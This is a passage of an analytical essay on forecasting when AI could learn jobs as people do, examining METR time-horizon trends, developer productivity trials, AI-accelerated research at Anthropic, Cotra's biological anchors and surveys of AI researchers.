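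Progress can still be gradual despite these failures. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once. If the same is true of whole jobs, forecasters should see AI need less and less correction for some time before it can work alone.

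The gap is widest for robots. Margondai and colleagues, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, report that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A factory can keep the parts, lighting and positions nearly constant, while kitchens vary. Household robots have little bearing on Patel's white-collar test, but they matter for definitions of AGI that include physical work.

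### Results where people already use AI

Trials with working professionals largely remove the effect of slow adoption. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to AI's effect on working time.

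That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part before, AI reduced working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three-fifths of a developer's work and 80% on the rest. If the developer submits only the work where AI saves 10%, the trial will measure a saving of 10% instead of the true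 38%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

Even an accurate measure of speed could miss what matters to an employer. In a March 2026 survey about AI tools, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because people may use AI for extra tasks that otherwise wouldn't have been worth their time. METR warns that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately.

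Company data show a similar difference between activity and finished products. In 2026, He and colleagues found that developers' pull requests had risen to 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

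These developers were already using AI, so slow adoption in its simplest form can't explain this. Companies may still have the same number of people to review code, test products and decide what to build, so the extra code waits. Alternatively, the AI's code may need more fixes, or developers may be splitting their work into smaller pieces. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow individual changes from the first draft to the customer, and compare companies that had reorganised with companies that hadn't.

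Anthropic is a useful case because it has early access to its own models and a strong incentive to use them well. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI had made the company's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. That is a large effect, and other companies may approach it as they catch up, but it is still far from AI doing the research without people.

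The share of people who have tried AI is a poor guide to how organisations use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure includes people who ask a chatbot for recipes, but an insurer may need years to let AI settle claims.

Upwork may offer the best chance to compare feasibility with adoption, because the Remote Labor Index uses projects from the site. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in such findings, and the shift alone doesn't show whether AI could have done the work. Researchers could offer clients a free AI attempt at each new project before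 a freelancer begins. If clients accepted the AI's work as often as the index predicts, slow adoption would explain why they still hire people for those projects. If they usually rejected it, the index would be missing something clients care about.

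## Extending measured trends

Extending a trend into the 2030s requires a measure that won't reach its maximum soon. Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, but tasks can always get longer. METR therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

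*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives a horizon of 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the leading model of April 2026. That figure is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model worked alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

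### From human times to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three stages:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task (√(2 × 8)).
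2. Each model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
3. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The curve in the second stage can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*)

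where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which makes *k* about 0.8. The curve then predicts that it would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance of success doesn't mean that the outcome of each task is uncertain.

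### Working out a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR reported in May 2026, would have to double 8.3 times to reach that length (log₂(1,000 / 3.1)). That would take 33 months at a four-month doubling time and 58 months at seven. Counting from the model's release in April 2026, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours in January 2029 or February 2031.

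The forecast date depends much more on the choice of doubling time than on the exact starting value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by five to eight months. Choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of four moves it by more than two years.

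The formula also starts from a single model, which may happen to lie above the trend. Malo and colleagues extended the fitted lines instead. The 80% horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours in January 2030 on the line fitted to models since 2023, and in August 2032 on the line fitted to models since 2019. It reaches 1,000 hours one doubling earlier, around September 2029 and January 2032 respectively. These dates are eight to eleven months later than the formula's.

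The doubling times may also be misleading, because some doublings of task length are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a 30-minute one. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. Leading models made most of the easier gain between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1, which had a 40-minute horizon, in December 2024. A trend line that starts in 2023 may be too steep as a result, though all eight leading models released after early 2025 also beat the trend up to that point.

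### What a 1,000-hour horizon leaves out

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same rule, six months of work by an agent at the Dutch call centre counts as a task of about five and a half minutes done up to 7,000 times. Many models already have a long enough horizon for that. Patel's six-month test is whether the AI understands the job better after all those calls, which the horizon doesn't measure.

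METR also makes its tasks self-contained so that people and models start with the same information. It compares the people to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and experienced employees would probably be faster. The human standard is therefore close to a worker on their first day, while the six-month test uses a worker who has had six months to learn. A model could improve for years relative to newcomers and still know less about a company than someone who has worked there for six months.

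Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that software scores every task, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. He concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer.

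But horizons differ greatly between fields. If a model's horizon in some kind of office work were a hundredth of its horizon in software, the office-work horizon would need another 6.6 doublings to reach the same target. That would add 27 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 47 months if it doubled every seven.

Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and a horizon of 1,000 hours is about 60 times that limit.

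METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks will shorten the extrapolation, but they won't measure learning unless the model has to use what it learned on earlier tasks.

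### Sudden surges or a steady rise

METR's curve implies that AI masters tasks of a given length fairly suddenly. With *k* at 0.8 and a doubling time of 129 days, as it has been since 2023, a model's chance of completing such a task rises from 5% to 95% in under four years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) warns that workers could be caught off guard if AI progressed like this across the whole economy.

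MIT's study, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, instead found gradual improvement across many tasks at once. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) notes that people can usually see gradual advances coming, which gives them time to prepare. Both results may be right, because METR tests agents mostly on software, while the MIT study covers text tasks from many occupations.

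If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the horizon is a poor summary of progress. Suppose a model's success rate at its old 50% horizon rises to 60%. Its horizon grows 1.7-fold if *k* is 0.8 but 7.6-fold if *k* is 0.2, even though the model has become only slightly more useful. A forecaster would then do better to extend the trend in the success rate itself.

OpenAI's records of its own work show something more like a steady rise. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The two gains were almost equal in percentage points.

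These four percentages allow a crude repeat of the extrapolation with newer figures. If tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's type of curve gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about 19 months.

| Starting point | Doublings to 1,000 hours | Doubling time | Date reached |
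|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon of 17.4 hours | 5.8 | 4 months | March 2028 |
| METR, 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 8.3 | 4 months | January 2029 |
| METR, 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 8.3 | 7 months | February 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% horizon of 2.2 hours | 8.8 | 5 months | June 2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% horizon of 16 minutes | 11.8 | 19 months | 2045 |

The last row is too weakly supported to be a serious forecast, because it depends on an 80% horizon far below the shortest tasks in the data and on a trend drawn through two points. But it shows that the same seven months of progress can look fast or slow depending on the success rate. Naam makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

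An employer would care more about the 80% figure, at least for work that is expensive to check. OpenAI's average also combines very different tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

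### Whether AI will speed up its own development

A constant doubling time assumes that AI research keeps producing improvements at the same rate. If AI does more of the research, each doubling could take less time than the last. Even a small, steady change in the doubling time can move the forecast date by about a year in either direction. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 8.3 doublings then take about 23 months, compared with 33 at a constant four months each. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, they take about 48 months.

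The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training hadn't caused the change.

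According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. People still ran the research and used the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

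It isn't clear whether the faster pace will last. If it does, every future doubling will take less time, whereas a single jump would bring the forecast date forward only once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower, at no less than 1.5 and then about 1.7.

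METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

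Even if the pace really doubled, the four-month doubling time shouldn't simply be halved, because it comes partly from models released after October 2025 and may already include some of the acceleration. Halving it would cut the 33 months to about 17.

Acceleration may also be limited to work with quick, reliable feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. Learning on the job depends heavily on those other tasks. An insurance claims handler, for example, has to wait months for results, and faster coding by Anthropic's researchers doesn't shorten that wait.

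AI research gets harder to automate once the easy improvements are gone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt speeding up a program that people had already improved 78 times. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people had spent about $2,500 for each 1%. No model was cheaper than people for budgets above $3,300, and some were never cheaper. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

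### What could slow the trend

Some of the recent growth may come from a change that companies can make only once. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress sped up as developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once this training takes a large share. A company that raises the share from 1% to 50% increases the computing used for this training 50-fold without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, so further growth depends on how quickly the company can get more chips and the electricity to run them.

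Longer tasks also make this kind of training slower. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, one attempt at a 1,000-hour task takes it 200 hours, or more than eight days, and it may then get only a single score. Developers can divide the task into parts and score each one, but that works badly when it takes months to discover that an early decision was wrong. They also need a supply of realistic long tasks, which take far more labour to build than short ones. A model that learned efficiently from a few examples would avoid much of this problem, but forecasters are trying to estimate when models will have that ability.

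METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Twelve months also covers only about three doublings at the faster rate, while the extrapolation from 3.1 hours requires more than eight.

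### AI Futures' dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on time horizons and partly on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. According to Witkin, it has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group moved its dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. It gives at least a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance slightly below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

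These dates depend on two assumptions that the evidence supports unevenly. The first is that progress on checkable benchmark tasks carries over to real research. OpenAI's figures support this at a 50% success rate but much less clearly at 80%. The second is that faster research keeps producing still faster research. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, but a year of data from one company can't show how long it will continue. The recent past is also an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

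AI Futures' date is also about AI research rather than learning an ordinary job. A forecaster who uses it for the six-month test has to add the time an automated researcher would need to find a better way of learning. That could take weeks if Kokotajlo is right, or years if the problem needs slow experiments in real workplaces.

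## Estimating from the computation and data a person needs

Forecasts based on time horizons extend a trend in what AI can already do. Another approach starts from people, the only learners known to meet the standard. If forecasters can estimate how much computation and data a person needs to learn, they might be able to predict when AI will learn as well by estimating when developers can supply the same amounts.

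Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2020. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux", but many later forecasters started from them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

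Cotra assumed that computation would be the main limit on AI progress. She measured it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. She asked how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that many.

For the first question, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. It isn't obvious which computation to count, so she made six guesses, called biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

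| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium-horizon network | The examples last 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
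| Long-horizon network | The examples last 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many weights as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six guesses are far too low.

Cotra calculated the three network anchors in four steps:

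1. Assume that the model does about as many operations as a brain for each second's worth of data. For text, that is three or four words, roughly what a person reads in a second.
2. Work out how many weights such a model would have if it resembled existing networks.
3. Use measured trends to estimate how many training examples that many weights require.
4. Multiply by the length of each example, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped.

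A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that is learning to run a business may not get it for months. Cotra considered the length of this delay the largest uncertainty in her estimate. She thought a model might need long training examples to become an efficient learner, because it can practise learning a skill only by going through the whole process many times.

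That makes the long-horizon anchor the most relevant one for the six-month test. A thousand hours of work is 3.6 million seconds, about a ninth of the middle value in that anchor's range. At that length, the anchor implies roughly 10³⁶ operations.

The evolution anchor is not a firm upper limit. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also mean simulating the animals' environment, which could take far more computation.

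### Turning computation into a date

Cotra answered her second question by extending three trends. She assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

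In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040, partly because she no longer thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, and that efficient learning would probably come later. Her 2040 median is therefore for something she expected before human-level learning.

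Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters, mostly because algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed. She had studied this trend least, and assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who found from Epoch AI's data that the true figure was about 200%, a threefold gain each year. Cotra's estimates of spending and prices had been fairly accurate.

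Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. Matching the performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than it had originally. The number of operations needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her argument was reasonable, but later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

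Multiplying all the trends gives the yearly growth in effective computation, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while Crox's comparison found 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the model's median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

For the six-month test, the faster growth brings the date forward by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and 10³⁶ is 12.5 powers of ten higher. Developers would reach that around 2043 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and around 2032 at 10.7-fold. Patel argues in his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that training runs can't keep growing at recent rates after 2030, because of limits on chips, power and money. If training runs stopped growing in 2030 and algorithms kept improving threefold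 a year, the date would be about 2035.

The length of the examples has less effect on the estimated date. GPT-6 Astra can learn a new puzzle game within one session, so perhaps a model can become a good learner by practising on short tasks. If ten-hour examples were enough, the computation needed would fall a hundredfold, but at 10.7-fold growth a year, the date would be only two years earlier.

### A lifetime of computation

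AI companies have already passed the simplest version of the lifetime anchor. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimates a human lifetime of computation at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which is close to the earlier figure of 10²⁴ given how rough these estimates are. Published estimates for training are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Using the 10²⁴ figure, GPT-4 took 20 human lifetimes of computation and Grok 4 took 500, yet neither can learn a job the way a new employee does.

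Cotra's lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than 10²⁴, because she expected machines to use computation less efficiently than the brain does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she put the difference at about 300-fold, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph objected that such comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, and were therefore poor evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

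Whether companies have passed even the adjusted anchor depends on how fast algorithms have improved, because her figure of 10²⁸ operations assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, well over the anchor. If they improved 30% a year, it was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷, a fifth of the anchor.

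AI may not yet learn as well as people because the brain does more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain would have to do 5 × 10¹⁷ a second for its computation over a lifetime to equal the computation used to train Grok 4. That is possible, but the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated only 10¹³ from a study of the retina.

Worse algorithms are a more likely explanation. If training methods were already as efficient as the brain, researchers would have had little room to improve them threefold every year. Greenblatt's argument also supports this explanation. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations uses over 3,000 human lifetimes of computation, so a model that learned as efficiently as the best human learners, with a similar amount of computation, would quickly become vastly superhuman. Since that hasn't happened, models must either learn less from each experience or need more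 computation to learn the same amount.

An estimate based on one lifetime may also leave out most of the computation that produced the brain. In the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one commenter compares a newborn's brain to a network that evolution has already trained. Another replies that the genome is tiny compared with the information in the brain's connections. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 100 trillion connections, so genes can't set the strength of each one. But 750 megabytes is plenty to encode a very good learning method, and a lifetime estimate doesn't include the computation evolution used to find it.

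The computation a brain does while learning one job would be cheap to buy. In 1,000 hours of work, a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. Cotra's revised estimate for 2020 was about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so that much computation would cost about $3,600. An employer would pay that to train a new worker. If someone found an algorithm as good as the brain's, a shortage of computation probably wouldn't delay AI's learning on the job for long.

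### Words heard and words read

The gap in data is much larger than the gap in computation. BabyLM, a project to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets, sets its upper limit at 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. In 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, or about 270,000 times as many words as the child hears.

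These ratios exaggerate how badly models learn, because the models also learn much more. A 13-year-old doesn't know contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. A fair comparison would use a model that knows only what the child knows. In her 2022 update, Cotra suggested a test of this kind, in which a model should do well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Models trained within BabyLM's limit can learn a good deal of grammar, but they are far from useful as office assistants.

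Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. A commenter on Cotra's update estimates that the senses deliver about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits over 30 years. At 20 bits a token, Llama 3's training text comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure a 30-year-old has had about three times as much data as the model.

Counting every bit probably overestimates how much data a person needs, since most of what people see is repetitive. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and still learned language well enough to write books. Her case suggests that people don't need most of the 10¹⁵ bits to learn to speak and reason, though she had touch, smell and a lot of skilled teaching.

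Patel gives no calculation for his claim that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. Going by the word counts, models need 100,000 to 300,000 times as many words as people do, so a million is plausible for language, if somewhat high. It is far too high for games, since the gap is about a hundredfold in Go and has disappeared in some Atari games. The gap varies too much between tasks for one number to describe it, and Patel's number applies only to training, not to what a model learns within a session.

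### How fast the data gap could close

If the gap shrinks by the same factor every year, the time it takes to close is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly gain)

A 100,000-fold gap would close in 10.5 years at a threefold yearly gain and in 6.4 years at a sixfold gain, which means 2037 or 2033 if we count from the end of 2026. At Cotra's 30% a year, it would take 44 years. Starting from Patel's million-fold gap instead would add about two years at the threefold rate.

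The threefold rate for algorithms measures savings in computation, which a method can achieve by using more data, so it is a poor fit for this estimate. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla performed better than the company's earlier model Gopher, using about as much computation, a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. By the usual measure this was an improvement in the algorithm, even though the extra text made the model's training less like a child's learning.

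A forecaster needs to know how much less experience models require each year to reach the same skill, regardless of how much computation they use. Programs learning Atari games needed 924 hours of play per game in 2015 and about two in 2021, a 2.8-fold improvement in data efficiency each year. So gains this fast are possible when researchers aim for them. But these programs learned one game at a time, and researchers could test a new idea in days.

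With language, companies had the easier option of finding more text. In the discussion of Cotra's update, one commenter cited an estimate that only 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available, while her median model needed 22 trillion examples. Another expected researchers to turn to data efficiency, and said they would be surprised if the shortage still seemed as serious in 2025. Alibaba has since trained a model on 36 trillion tokens. Companies can't do this for a particular job, because they can't find more of one employer's cases online.

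A constant yearly rate could also be the wrong model. If data efficiency depends on one missing idea, the gap might hardly change for years and then close almost at once.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but strong AI didn't follow.

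Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extend a graph of available computing power, but he knew almost nothing about the other two factors.

Yudkowsky also thinks brains and computers use computation too differently for their totals to be comparable. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the parts in turn, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a long chain of steps. Neurons are also noisy, while transistors are exact. He concludes that a skilled designer could build a mind with much less computation than a brain uses. He parodies the method by asking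 whether AGI should arrive once technology can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain runs on.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI improved steadily with more power and was only now approaching the brain's level. He thought both were true of computation. On his blog, Cold Takes, he treats the anchors as a rough upper limit on how long AI will take to arrive, not as exact predictions. He argues that once developers can afford to build AI by brute force, they will either do so or already have found a cheaper way. A better method would make AI arrive earlier, so the possibility of one doesn't weaken the limit.

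Yudkowsky answers that the limit holds only if brute force works at all. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, which counts against him. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody has tested his exact claim. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has so far followed effective computation, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

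His objection is stronger for learning than for performance. More computation has made models much better at their tasks, as Cotra's method assumed, but even hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of computation hasn't produced a model that learns from experience as efficiently as a person. The anchors are therefore better evidence for when computers will be powerful enough than for when researchers will find the right algorithm.

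Cotra thought her model gave too much probability to the first few years, when a shortage of data or the need for testing could hold AI back even if computation was affordable. She also thought it gave too little to distant dates such as 2075, because by then someone would probably have found another way to develop the AI she was forecasting.

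## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

Forecasts based on trends or on the brain depend on a few people's modelling choices. Surveys collect the judgement of many people, who may know things that trend lines don't show, such as which methods keep failing in their own laboratories. But none of the best-known surveys includes a question about when AI will learn a job as quickly as a new employee, so a forecaster has to infer that date from answers about other events.

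The longest series of surveys comes from Grace's group, AI Impacts. Its surveys of AI researchers had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to the group's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### From three answers to a curve

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, offered each $50, and got replies from 15%. The two earlier surveys covered only two of the conferences.

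The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This curve starts at 0% today and rises smoothly towards 100%. It is determined by two numbers, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it over time.

Suppose a respondent gives the event a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 9 years fits these answers almost perfectly:

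*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/9) × e^(−*t*/9)

It gives an 11% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. It also supplies answers the respondent never gave, such as a 65% chance within 20 years.

A second respondent might expect everything to take five times as long, with a 50% chance after 75 years. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 30 years. By then the first respondent's curve is at 85% and the second's is at 15%, so the average matches neither respondent's view. The 30-year figure also differs from the average of their two 50% dates, which is 45 years.

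A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a forecast that puts 20% on "never". When people answered "never" or "infinity", the researchers entered 100 million years. They found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They define full automation of labour the same way, but for occupations instead of tasks. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

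| Survey | 50% year, all tasks | 50% year, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

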